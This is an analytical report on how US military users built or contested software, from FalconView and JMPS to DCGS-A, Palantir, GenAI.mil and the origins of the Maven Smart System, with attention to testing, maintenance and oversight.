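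The Navy got FalconView through the persistence of John Bennett, a Marine aviator in the office that managed naval planning systems. He posted hundreds of discs to squadrons before anyone had certified the program, and drafted endorsements for units to send to the Navy's top staff. When network managers removed FalconView from one machine, they would later find it on several others. The Navy approved its distribution in 1998.

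FalconView never had a large guaranteed budget. Organisations paid for the features they wanted, usually in sums below $200,000, and everyone received the results. Air Force special operations paid for a calculation of which radars could detect an aircraft over hilly ground, and soldiers used it to work out what they would see from an observation post. Pyles had to look for more work every few months. This uncertainty kept his team attentive to users but made it hard to pay for deeper repairs to ageing code.

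### Tools built on top of FalconView

From 2000, Georgia Tech published interfaces that let other people's programs control FalconView or add buttons to it. These made FalconView what von Hippel calls a toolkit, and users built on it.

Paul Hastert, an Air Force Reserve aviator, wrote Excel2FV, which turned spreadsheets of intelligence data into map layers. Officers used it in 2002 during Operation Anaconda, a battle in Afghanistan, when they could no longer manage their data. Hastert changed the program almost daily in response to their requests. One officer who helped manage the battle told Lindsay that the program had saved lives many times.

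Excel2FV also shows why certifiers worry. Hastert disguised it as a Microsoft Word document because the headquarters network was unlikely to accept an unauthorised program. The officers got a tool they badly needed, but in the middle of a battle they were relying on code that had bypassed the normal checks. Lindsay's evidence for its value is testimony from its author and a grateful user, and includes no independent test of its accuracy.

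Other tools disappeared, including Quiver, a database that an intelligence officer aboard the carrier USS Kitty Hawk wrote to organise information on targets and threats and produce briefing slides. Lindsay, then a naval officer, helped improve it. The Navy's information technology command disliked Quiver because it competed with an expensive official system. The command planned to copy Quiver's features and wait for its supporters to move to new postings. According to Lindsay, the official version never reproduced what had made Quiver successful. FalconView survived similar opposition because it had sponsors outside the hostile offices, engineers who stayed in their jobs, and a few officers who remained involved for years.

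### The official replacement

In 1998 the services started the Joint Mission Planning System (JMPS) as the program of record to replace FalconView. The Navy did not want to depend on an Air Force product. A Carnegie Mellon study had also raised the fair concern that FalconView's software suite, though well designed, relied too much on particular people to last. FalconView's own developers knew it needed a major overhaul, but the new development money went to JMPS.

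Northrop Grumman won the main JMPS contract in 1999, with $50 million to reproduce the existing suite on a more modern foundation. It originally aimed to finish within 18 months, but by early 2006 there was still no certified operational version. Lindsay put FalconView's total cost since 1993 at about $20 million and expected JMPS to cost well over $1 billion in its first decade.

He blames officials' misunderstanding of why FalconView succeeded. In his view, it succeeded because its engineers talked to aircrew constantly, often daily. Officials thought it succeeded because it ran on a PC, so they ordered another PC program. His example is how each system shared data. FalconView users opened and emailed files much as they would any office document. JMPS met a written requirement to make data transportable by using a database server and a complicated series of mouse clicks. The contractor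 had met the requirement as written, but the wording hadn't conveyed what users meant.

The ratio of 50 to one exaggerates the advantage of user-led development. JMPS had to serve aircraft across several services, including advanced jets that could not fly without it. The $20 million covered only FalconView, while a separate contract covered the companion program that did much of the flight planning. The government had already paid for the maps. Thorn, who ran JMPS until 2002, later estimated that FalconView's methods could have delivered everything JMPS promised for $200 million. His estimate is a retrospective guess, but it compares similar amounts of work and still suggests a saving of about four-fifths. Lindsay relied heavily on interviews with FalconView's supporters, although several of them had also worked on the official programs.

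Neither system eliminated the other. The original JMPS mapping component had so many problems that Georgia Tech got a contract in 2003 to adapt FalconView's. By December 2014 many US combat aircraft used JMPS, and there were plans to put FalconView at the core of its framework, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *The Bird’s Eye* (2014). The institute, which developed FalconView, put its distribution at about 80,000 users, but that figure is hard to check because anyone in government could copy the program. Special Operations Command was then paying for versions with three-dimensional views and versions for tablets.

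### A maintenance officer's tools in the 82nd Airborne

Soldiers in 2025 had much more powerful software to build on. The 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion, part of the 82nd Airborne Division, began using tools it had built itself that October, according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. The tools run inside the Maven Smart System, which an Army corps and its contractors had developed for much larger tasks. They combine records on people, equipment and property to show commanders in real time how ready the battalion is to deploy. The division has to be able to send troops anywhere in the world within 18 hours.

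The battalion's chief maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, built several of the data tools. He had never used a platform like Maven before 2025, but he noticed what it could do and started building because "no one told me I couldn't". He fits von Hippel's description of a lead user, someone who has a pressing need and benefits immediately from meeting it. The tools have begun to spread to the brigade above.

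Officers in the battalion say the tools reduce monotonous staff work and speed up decisions, but they gave DefenseScoop no figures for hours saved or mistakes avoided. Still, this is a sensible job for a user-built tool, because the people who receive its output can check much of it. If the screen shows ten working vehicles, somebody can walk to the motor pool and count them. But the combined records are more sensitive than the separate ones, because they could show an enemy which units can deploy.

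### Why VECTOR disappeared within days

A non-commissioned officer built VECTOR on Army Vantage, another Palantir platform. A message circulating among soldiers in early 2026 advertised it as a way to write performance evaluations and prepare for promotion boards, the panels of senior leaders that decide who moves up a rank. The message claimed that VECTOR used past board data and scoring rubrics to show soldiers how they compared with their peers. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* reports that the Army suspended it within days for a "compliance review".

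An Army spokesperson denied that VECTOR had access to historical or sensitive data but did not explain why the Army had taken it down. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that if VECTOR lacked the data, it was an experiment that wasn't ready for general use, and that if it had the data, somebody needed to explain how its author had obtained them.

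A soldier could read an evaluation that VECTOR had drafted and check it herself, but she had no way to check an estimate of how a promotion board would rank her. If the estimate was wrong, she might prepare for the wrong things and never find out why she had failed. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, thought a working tool could save time and help candidates whose superiors write badly, but said it would need testing for accuracy and security.

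The Army was open to using software in promotions. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reports an official plan to use AI to reduce the pool of candidates, with humans making the judgements. VECTOR's developer had worked in the same sensitive area without official authority.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, later said the Army had "briefly" taken VECTOR offline to make sure it met security and governance rules. He called such reviews standard for new tools, and praised both VECTOR and the 82nd's software as examples of what he wanted soldiers to do. His wording suggests that VECTOR came back online, though he did not say so.

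### A playground with a fence

Garciga compares the Army's approach to building a safe playground, with a fence and cameras, where soldiers should be able to experiment freely with commercial tools. He argues that the Army should trust its people and accept some mistakes, provided it protects the data. He says that when someone tries to do intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it, technical controls usually catch the attempt and the Army treats it as a training problem.

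Military personnel can get basic access to Vantage with their identity card and a certificate in cyber awareness, and then create their own applications. Davis and VECTOR's developer therefore did not need to disguise their programs as Word documents or find sponsors outside the chain of command. Although soldiers control what they build, the Army decides whether it stays available, and a tool on a central platform is much easier to stop than one a pilot carries on a disc. Navy network managers tried for years to get rid of FalconView and failed, while VECTOR was gone within days.

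This is more secure than the 1990s approach, because the platform can limit which data a tool reads and officials can see who is using it. It helps less with accuracy, because a tool can comply with every access rule and still add up the wrong column. Haelig worries that the rules for reviewing soldiers' tools have not kept up with the push for speed, and that the same gap would matter far more in combat than in paperwork.

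The Army has also started to organise the experimenting. *Soldiers Don't Wait for AI. They Build It* (Daker and Sulzona, 2026) describes a five-day contest the Army held in April 2026, in which 42 teams built AI workflows on Vantage while Palantir's engineers taught classes and answered questions. This gives soldiers the close contact with engineers that helped FalconView, but it also ties their skills and tools to one company's product. The government owned FalconView, so it could copy and change the software without paying for a licence.

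Another approach is to have builders think about upkeep first. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* invited personnel to propose projects by February 2026 and asked them to name a long-term owner for each one. This addresses one of the weaknesses listed in Lindsay's comparison, although a named owner still needs time and money to maintain the software.

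### GenAI.mil arrives on every desktop

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to commercial language models. It began with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to learn it and build it into their work immediately. Unlike FalconView, GenAI.mil came from the department's leadership and went to people who had not asked for it.

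Many did not know what to do with GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, which drew on interviews about a week after the launch, reported that some Army staff wondered whether the pop-up announcing the site was a hack. Users complained that they had little training or guidance beyond a ban on entering personal data. They did not know who could read their questions or whether companies would use them to train models. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the site until somebody told him which tasks it was for. An infantry corporal used it to draft his company's standard procedures and said it raised points he had missed, but he warned that users had to check everything it wrote.

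The interviews covered a small number of mostly anonymous people, so they show what kinds of trouble users had but not how common it was. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), had promised free training for all employees. Some sessions may well have existed by then, but people were getting orders to use the tool before they had learned how.

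The announcement presented Gemini's use of Google Search as a safeguard against invented answers. But a defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the tool seemed to draw on stored web pages unless users turned this off, which he considered disastrous for work that needs verifiable sources. Both views can be right, since web pages may help with a general question but don't belong in an answer that should come only from approved military documents. An untrained officer wouldn't know that the setting existed, so whoever chose the default effectively decided which sources she used.

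The platform has grown quickly since then. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets personnel build "agents" (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) by describing them in ordinary language. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* gives examples such as summarising action items and drafting award nominations. By July GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to the department's chief AI officer (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September an official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

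These numbers show that people are opening the site and building things. They are weaker evidence of usefulness than FalconView's 13,000 users in 1997, because FalconView's early users chose it over an official product, while Hegseth ordered people to use GenAI.mil. An agent also counts towards the total even if its author abandons it after an afternoon.

The department has responded to at least part of the training complaint. A GenAI.mil task force has placed technical experts in operational units to help them fit the tools into their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Garciga says the Army offers online modules, vendor courses, and a lunchtime session every other week that hundreds of people attend. The Army has more than a million personnel, so most will still be learning from colleagues or by trial and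 error.

### Do language models change Lindsay's balance?

Language models clearly make it easier for users to build their own software. Davis had no previous experience with the platform, and an officer can describe an agent in plain English instead of programming it. She doesn't need to write a complete specification either, because she can try the result and correct it, much as Sandford did with Georgia Tech's engineers. Von Hippel's theory predicts that many more users will build software when it is easier to do so, and the number of agents on GenAI.mil fits that prediction.

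Writing a program is only part of the work, though. Suppose a sergeant spends two hours a week on a report, and a program that does it for her takes 60 hours to write. The program saves that much time in 30 weeks, or in three weeks if a language model cuts the writing to six hours. Now suppose that testing the program, documenting it and reviewing its security takes another 40 hours, with or without the model. The model then cuts the total from 100 hours to 46, and the time needed to save those hours from 50 weeks to 23. Testing, documentation and security review rise from 40% of the work to 87%.

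With these invented numbers, the sergeant has a strong reason to skip the checks, since without them her tool would save as much time as it took to build in less than a month. The Army's interest is different, because 30 units sharing one checked tool would save 60 hours a week between them and make up the time taken to build and check it within the first week. If each unit built its own, the reviews would take 1,200 hours in total and probably wouldn't get done. Garciga says that spotting duplicated efforts in so large an organisation is already his office's biggest challenge.

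AI models may also reduce the work involved in some of the checking. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents for parts of the paperwork behind an authority to operate, the formal approval to run software on a military network. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up accreditation for outside vendors, and it plans to add advanced AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Contractors can also use language models to write code, and if these efforts to speed up approval work, they will remove some of the delay that drove users to build their own tools.

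A tool can pass security approval and still give wrong answers. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military planning, and found it lacking in computational and geospatial reasoning. Newer models may do better, but a planner who builds an agent to compare routes has to test it on distances and fuel, because well-written answers can contain arithmetic errors. Such tests are necessary for a home-made tool that recommends where to send a convoy, but not for one that helps with award nominations.

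AI could make user-written software easier or harder to maintain. When Quiver's supporters moved on, they took their knowledge of it with them. A successor today could ask a language model to explain the code, and an agent's plain-English instructions are easier to read than thousands of lines of code. But an author who never understood the code cannot tell her successor why it works or when it fails. An agent may also start behaving differently when the supplier updates the underlying model, even though nobody in the unit has changed anything.

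Tools that sort records or draft routine documents are good candidates for soldiers to build, as long as a reader can catch the errors and the unit can go back to the old method. A tool that affects targeting or troop movements needs an independent test and an owner who will stay after its author is posted elsewhere. Its users are the most likely to notice when it is failing, and the Army has to give them time away from their main jobs to report and fix faults. Thorn and Fleming's squadron commander gave them time away from theirs in 1981, when he took them off the flying schedule to write their first planner.

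## The US Army intelligence system that its analysts tried to replace

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was the US Army's main system for handling intelligence during the war in Afghanistan. Unlike FalconView, it came out of formal procurement. The requirement began in the Pentagon, and large defence contractors built the system. By 2010 commanders in Afghanistan were asking for a commercial product from Palantir instead. The dispute lasted most of a decade and went through two courts. Palantir eventually won a contract to replace part of DCGS-A, and testers then had trouble establishing whether its software worked any better.

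### One database for many kinds of intelligence

A brigade's intelligence analyst may have an intercepted phone call, a drone video and an informer's report that all concern the same bomb-maker. If these are in separate databases, she has to search each one and combine the results by hand. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Major General Stephen Fogarty, head of the Army's Intelligence and Security Command, said the Army had faced this problem in Afghanistan, where databases were often incompatible.

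The Army wanted DCGS-A to combine 16 older applications into one system. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office, the system would sort reports into individuals, units, equipment, facilities, events and organisations. It would also merge reports about the same person or thing (which analysts call fusion) and display the results. Units from divisions down to companies would use it for all their intelligence work, including weather and terrain.

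In her ruling on a later lawsuit over DCGS-A, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Marian Horn (2016) traces the requirement for the system to a joint Pentagon document. Fighting in Kuwait and Iraq in the early 1990s had persuaded the Defense Department that the Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps needed intelligence systems that could share data. It remains unclear which office turned this into the Army's detailed requirement. That requirement had to meet the needs of four services and every level of command, while a battalion in Afghanistan mainly wanted to know who was burying bombs along its roads. By 2012 the Army had been developing DCGS-A for about ten years.

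### Three failing verdicts in 2012

Army testers first tried a new version in a laboratory in Arizona in 2011. Users could carry out all key missions, although they had to do some of the fusion by hand. An essential function failed every 3.8 hours on average, while the requirement was 160 hours between failures. DOT&E still considered the system mature enough to enter production before a field test. In May and June 2012, a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division operated it at Fort Stewart, Georgia, and DOT&E failed it on all three criteria of an operational test.

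| Verdict | What it means | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not effective | The unit could not do its mission properly with the system | Barriers between the Secret and Top Secret areas broke up the analysts' work |
| Not suitable | The unit could not depend on the system in daily use | A reboot or failure interrupted key tasks about every 8 hours; analysts often had to redo lost work; some had inadequate training |
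| Not survivable | The system could not withstand attack, in this case through computer networks | It neither protected against cyber threats adequately nor detected them |

The workflow broke down because the Army had put the fusion tools only in a separate enclave for material classified above Secret, while most of the data was Secret. Analysts had to send Secret data into the enclave through an electronic guard, fuse it, and send the result back out before the rest of the headquarters could use it. The tools for directing sensors were also in the enclave, but the people who used them needed to work beside the operations staff outside.

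In the laboratory, only a secured door had separated the two areas, but at Fort Stewart there were guarded entrances and concertina wire. The 2011 test had included users, but the laboratory was so unlike a field headquarters that the test couldn't show how much this separation would slow them down.

The Army solved the problem by removing the enclave, but this also removed the semi-automated fusion software, so the reduced version, Release 1, no longer fully met the fusion requirement. DOT&E found it at least as good as the systems already in use, which was a weak standard because units in Afghanistan were complaining about those systems. The Pentagon approved full deployment in December 2012.

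The Washington Times (2013) obtained a restricted report on DCGS-A by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report found that users needed 80 hours of basic training and could still find the system difficult, because they had to handle many components and screens. Later tests suggested that 80 hours was far too little, although two working weeks is a reasonable time for a full-time analyst to spend learning her main tool.

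### Requests for Palantir from Afghanistan

Palantir's software, later called Gotham, also combined data from different sources and helped analysts find links between people, places and events. Army units in Afghanistan saw special operations forces using it and asked for it. In a November 2011 memo, the 82nd Airborne Division wrote that hard analytical problems took several days with the existing tools and a few hours with Palantir. It argued that the delay led to missed opportunities and unnecessary risk.

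This is the most specific claim a unit made for Palantir, but it did not come from a controlled test. Palantir's *Complaint* (2016), which opened the lawsuit, quotes the same words about days and hours from a request the 3rd Infantry Division sent in May 2012. The units had evidently shared their text, so the two requests are not independent measurements. The quoted passages also leave out which problems the analysts timed and whether the faster answers were correct.

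Other officers were blunter. In February 2012, one in the 82nd's counter-bomb cell complained that DCGS-A was more of a frustration than a help, and added, "Palantir actually works." Army generals said that December that they had granted nine of the 13 requests for Palantir's software received by then. An aide to Representative Duncan Hunter, a persistent critic of DCGS-A, replied that some commanders had waited months or had gone outside the Army for approval. By 2015, Palantir had counted 28 requests.

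General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, had the Army Test and Evaluation Command study Palantir's software in 2012. According to Palantir, the command's April report found that 96% of the personnel surveyed thought the software supported their missions effectively, and it recommended more Palantir servers in Afghanistan. The company alleged that the Army then destroyed this report and issued another that left out the statement that Palantir could meet the Army's requirements. Odierno ordered an investigation, and a memo of 17 October 2012 cleared the Army of wrongdoing over the report, according to Inside Defense.

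That investigation was about officials' conduct and did not settle how good the software was. The survey couldn't either, because although nearly everyone who answered valued Palantir, their approval doesn't show how many more bombs they found with it or how often it pointed them to the wrong person.

### The Army's case for keeping its own system

The Army's main objection was that Palantir's software did not work well with other systems. Fogarty said that when a brigade chose it, other intelligence systems could not fully access the brigade's data. Suppose a brigade builds a good picture of a bomb-making network in software that neighbouring units can't search. Its own analysts work faster, but analysts in those units may miss a connection. Because much of the disadvantage falls on other units, a brigade's request for the software is weak evidence that it is best for the whole force.

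Palantir disputed this. It alleged that a 2013 assessment by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had found its product open and interoperable, and that Pentagon funding for the assessment ended before MITRE could issue a final report. DCGS-A also had trouble sharing data. Users told GAO that the different versions in the field made it harder to share intelligence.

The Army also argued that Palantir did much less than DCGS-A. Major General Harold Greene, a senior procurement official, estimated that it performed 8 to 10% of the functions that DCGS-A required. But that percentage is a poor measure of Palantir's value, because an analyst may spend most of her day using those functions. Some users were content with DCGS-A. Colonel Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer, said he had used it to produce daily reports in eastern Afghanistan and it had met his requirements.

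Ownership was another difference. An Army analysis in 2015 distinguished commercial software, where the vendor owns the code, from software that the government owns. With commercial software, the Army may have to rely on the vendor for changes, and it may struggle to move its data elsewhere if the price rises. But the Army's own plans also relied on one supplier. Officials wanted a single contractor to develop the whole next version of DCGS-A, arguing that the tasks were too closely connected to divide.

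DOT&E wanted to test DCGS-A directly against commercial products. In its 2013 review of the program, *Distributed Common Ground System*, it reported that it and the Army had not agreed on what such a test should contain. The 2014 review, which has the same title, noted that the Army had addressed earlier recommendations but gave no results from a comparison.

### The 2015 tests and the training behind them

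The revised system, Release 2, did much better. The Army had put fusion tools in both the Secret and Top Secret areas and given them the same database structure. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a brigade of the 1st Armored Division using Release 2 in an exercise at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May 2015. Testers planted clues to ten enemy activities among terabytes of other data, some of it adapted from real wars, without telling the brigade what the activities were.

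The analysts found the clues to all ten. They found a bomb factory so quickly that the enemy side set up a second and then a third. They also uncovered a plot to kill a mayor, but the brigade commander decided that other operations mattered more and did not intervene. The analysts had more difficulty with conventional forces. They tracked enemy vehicles accurately, for example, but sometimes assigned them to the wrong unit.

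DOT&E concluded that DCGS-A was effective, and that it was suitable if the Army trained its users intensively and gave them refresher training at their home bases. It was still not survivable, because the Army networks it connected to had weaknesses.

The brigade had taken a course on the new equipment and gone through three collective training events in the eight months before the test. Most of its users had also trained with DCGS-A for an earlier exercise. DOT&E estimated that this was equivalent to 18 to 24 months of training for an average unit. The brigade's intelligence officers compared the training with what a tank crew needs. The brigade had also worked out procedures for using the software together. Analysts said their skills faded unless they used the system constantly.

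The favourable result therefore applies to a brigade that had prepared for far more than 80 hours. The Army had improved both the software and the training, so the test could not separate their effects. Users did not like the system any better after practising with it during the trial. In three surveys, they gave its usability average scores of 49 to 50 out of 100, while commercial firms generally consider 70 acceptable.

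Some of their difficulties came from choices that the software left to them. Battalion analysts complained that exchanging data with the brigade took hours. A later laboratory test found that they had been using a method meant for quick updates, which opened a new connection for every item, so a file with 951 items needed 951 connections. Other methods sent everything through one connection, which could cut the time for a large database from about two hours to less than 20 minutes. The brigade had avoided the scheduled method because it didn't want to be tied to fixed times, although users could have scheduled a transfer for a minute or two ahead. The Army planned to change the training, but making the faster method the default would have burdened users less.

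The Army had ordered the brigade to use new software for requesting sensors, but its users went back to a spreadsheet and a chat program because a request took over an hour in the new tool and minutes in the old ones. Analysts who handled human sources lost about 130 hours of work when another tool failed twice. They asked to return to simpler software, and the testers agreed.

Opinions of DCGS-A differed between levels of command. The brigade commander said it helped produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks, almost the same praise that the 82nd had given Palantir. Battalion commanders and staffs found it little help once fighting started, and some of their analysts tracked the battle with pencil and paper and updated the database afterwards. The battalions were also annoyed that brigade analysts changed their entries without telling them.

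DOT&E had less data than it wanted because the Army's testers collected enough for only 61 of the 113 planned measures, which did not include those for fusion and targeting. Users believed that the target locations sent to the artillery were inaccurate. In 91 records, the median delay between receiving a report and sending out the target was about 30 minutes, long enough for a vehicle to have moved miles away, but the testers could not confirm that the delay caused the inaccuracies users reported.

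Reliability had improved. The system had a major failure about every 28 hours at the brigade's main command post, compared with every 16 hours in 2012. This was still far below the original requirement of 160 hours, but the Army Requirements Oversight Council, a headquarters body, had removed that requirement after the 2012 test.

### Palantir takes the Army to court

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop a new data platform for Increment 2, the next version of DCGS-A, and planned to reimburse the contractor's costs. Palantir sold a finished product at a fixed price, so it could not meet the terms. It protested to GAO, lost, and sued in June 2016.

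The case depended on a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. Before inviting bids, an agency must research the market and determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs, if necessary after reasonable changes to the product or the requirement. Studies for the Army in 2014 and 2015 had favoured combining commercial products with other software, but the Army concluded in a July 2015 market report that it could not buy Increment 2 as a commercial product. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit's appeal judges observed that the report made this claim about significant parts of the work without any supporting analysis.

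Judge Horn ruled in November 2016 that the Army had acted arbitrarily, and barred it from awarding the contract until it complied with the law. The Army's project manager had warned that delay would leave analysts with ageing software that was getting harder to maintain. Horn answered that the Army expected a long development period anyway, and that a suitable commercial product might reach analysts sooner. The appeals court upheld her injunction in September 2018.

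Federal News Network explained that the appeal judges required the Army to consider commercial products seriously but did not order it to buy Palantir's. The courts also did not find that Palantir's software was better than DCGS-A.

The law also let Palantir, as a supplier, get a judge to stop the contract. The analysts had no such power, and headquarters could keep refusing a brigade's requests for different software. The analysts' preference gained force because it matched the commercial interest of a company that could afford a long lawsuit. Quiver, the database that naval officers wrote for themselves, had no such company behind it.

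### Palantir's own version under test

After the injunction, the Army abandoned its plan for one large development and began updating DCGS-A through smaller "capability drops". Capability Drop 2 was a cloud database with tools for searching and analysing intelligence. The Army tried products from two vendors for it and chose Palantir, which also supplies the Maven Smart System.

DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* review for 2022 found that users could not bring in enough data from the required sources to perform their missions. Its review for 2023 reported signs that the analytical tools might work well with an adequate database, but the supply of data was still a problem. The Army had made the software available without formally fielding it.

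These findings partly support the Army's earlier argument about interoperability. Analysts had liked how Palantir displayed and searched data, but the system also had to take in data from hundreds of sources belonging to other organisations, and its popular interface did not make that easy. The tests were too limited to show how much of the trouble came from Palantir's software. DOT&E also attributed some of it to the Army's data-management organisation, doctrine and training.

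The tests also could not establish whether the resulting intelligence was accurate and complete. DOT&E rejected the Army's plan for an operational test because it relied on observers' notes, surveys, interviews and screenshots. To find errors, testers would have had to compare what the system took in from each source with the picture that analysts received. DOT&E had recommended automated tools for this work since 2014, but the Army still did not have them in 2023.

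Similar problems turned up in the Command Post Computing Environment, a separate Army program that combines several headquarters systems in one web-based display. DOT&E judged it effective in helping commanders and staffs follow a situation but found problems with its reliability, training and usability, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s command post tool provides commanders improved situational awareness*. DOT&E also asked for better data collection in future tests. The program's managers said they were improving the interface and working more closely with the testers than before.

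### Would analysts closer to the design have prevented this?

The designers' distance from users is a good explanation for the broken workflow of 2012. A brigade officer who directs sensors could have told them that she had to sit beside the operations staff, so tools behind a guarded fence would be little use to her. The Army based Release 2 on how an intelligence section would actually work, and that release did better.

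Other faults had less to do with distance. In 2015, the weather tool produced wrong forecasts because it accepted only four-letter station codes and the Air Force sent three-letter ones. Users can notice such a fault, but preventing it takes competent engineering and testing. Analysts in one brigade also can't easily judge whether the rest of the force can use their data, so giving them sole control over the requirement would have created other problems.

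No one has proven that Palantir's software led to better decisions. Many of its users believed it did, and their complaints about DCGS-A matched much of what testers found. But the Pentagon had not set measures for whether DCGS-A improved analysts' work, as GAO pointed out in 2013, so there was no baseline for comparison.

Testers could compare the systems using planted clues like those of 2015. They could give two brigades different systems but the same hidden plots and hours of training, then repeat the trial with other brigades to allow for differences in skill. They would record how many plots each brigade found, how long it took and how many innocent people it suspected. They would also need to give each brigade's findings to a neighbouring unit and see whether it could use them.

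## How an Army corps and its contractors built the Maven Smart System

While Palantir and the Army were still in court over DCGS-A, a small team at the Pentagon started a project that would bring the company back into Army headquarters and lead to the Maven Smart System, decision-support software for finding and striking targets. The 18th Airborne Corps, based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, developed the system from 2020 with at least 21 companies, including Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET case study, describes how the corps's artillery staff set goals for the developers, tested their work in exercises and switched off algorithms that had become less accurate.

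### From a satellite image to a rocket launcher

In an Army headquarters, a fire support element coordinates artillery, missiles and weapons dropped from aircraft. Without Maven, fire support staffs had no easy access to satellite images. They manually looked for targets, matched weapons to them and asked for permission to fire, with many chances for delay and error. Maven combines these steps in one program.

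| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Brings images and other sensor data together on one map | Choose which algorithms to run on the data |
| Detecting | Marks objects that may be targets | Intelligence analysts review the marked images |
| Choosing | Carries the request up the chain of command | Officers choose or dismiss targets and approve strikes |
| Firing | Sends the approved target to a firing unit | The unit fires |
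| Assessing damage | Stores the reports | Analysts examine what the strike did |

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, counted the human steps differently in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The system's developers placed humans at six points in the decision process. With Maven, software replaced the human at three of these points, and the human became a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

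Manson's count, based on reporting from 2023 and 2024, doesn't show how carefully people work at the points where they are still involved. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer working at that pace can reject any target, but he may add little to the algorithm's selection.

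In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Bragg became the first in the US Army to destroy a target found with AI. According to a Bloomberg account republished by OODA Loop, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a tank, and the system sent the order to a rocket launcher. The test showed that the connections between the program, the soldiers and the launcher worked. It did not show whether the algorithm could tell a tank from a lorry in a crowded town, because the target was a decommissioned tank on a training range.

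### A project that began with drone video

Project Maven started in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, in charge of its daily work. The team's publicly stated task was to use image recognition on drone video. The military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

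Work wanted algorithms in real use by the end of 2017, so the team sent some to special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix that the software examined each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and help them adjust the display. They considered, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder.

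The analysts started to see some value in the software when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had noticed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

Cukor believed that the military could improve AI and learn to trust it only by using it in real wars before it was reliable. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), a book excerpt, calls the decision to do so one of his most controversial. The visit to Somalia supports part of his argument, since nobody in a Pentagon office had anticipated the trouble with flickering labels. But the team could have found most such problems by having the same analysts use the software on recorded video, where its mistakes would have put nobody at risk.

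Cukor also wanted a single map on which an officer could click a white dot and get a target's coordinates. He hoped Google would build it, but Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew its contract. He then approached Palantir, which developed a pilot version over about six months while competing with other organisations.

### Who turned it towards artillery

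The Army first made a military intelligence brigade the project's main contact. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely to operations, which he had written about before coming to the Pentagon. He found allies at the 18th Airborne Corps in its commander, General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman who coordinated its fire support. In 2020 Kurilla directed the corps to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024).

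These three officers made the main choice, using money and political support that Work had provided at the start. The analysts whom the original project was supposed to help do not appear to have taken part in the decision. Probasco reports that the change set back the intelligence community's plans for the funding and caused tension with the artillery side. She gives no figure, and the project's budget is classified.

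CSET praises the Pentagon's leaders for changing direction when they saw an opportunity to improve artillery. Manson reports that Cukor and his backers had always meant to use AI for targeting, although officials publicly described the project as a way to analyse surveillance video. Both accounts can be true if the Army changed its partner unit and its spending while Cukor's aim stayed the same. In that case, the intelligence community was helping to pay for a project that Cukor wanted to use to build something for other users.

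The choice also affected how officers measured success. Kurilla judged the developers by how efficiently the corps handled targets, rather than by whether they finished planned software on time. This let them drop ideas that didn't help, but it favoured improvements in speed and staffing, which are easier to measure in an exercise than whether the targets would be right in a war.

### What happened in each 90-day cycle

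The corps and its contractors worked in cycles of about 90 days. O'Callaghan set goals for the next version instead of writing a detailed requirement. About 70% of the funding came through a broad agency announcement, a notice inviting companies to propose research on a general problem. The Army Research Laboratory managed the announcement.

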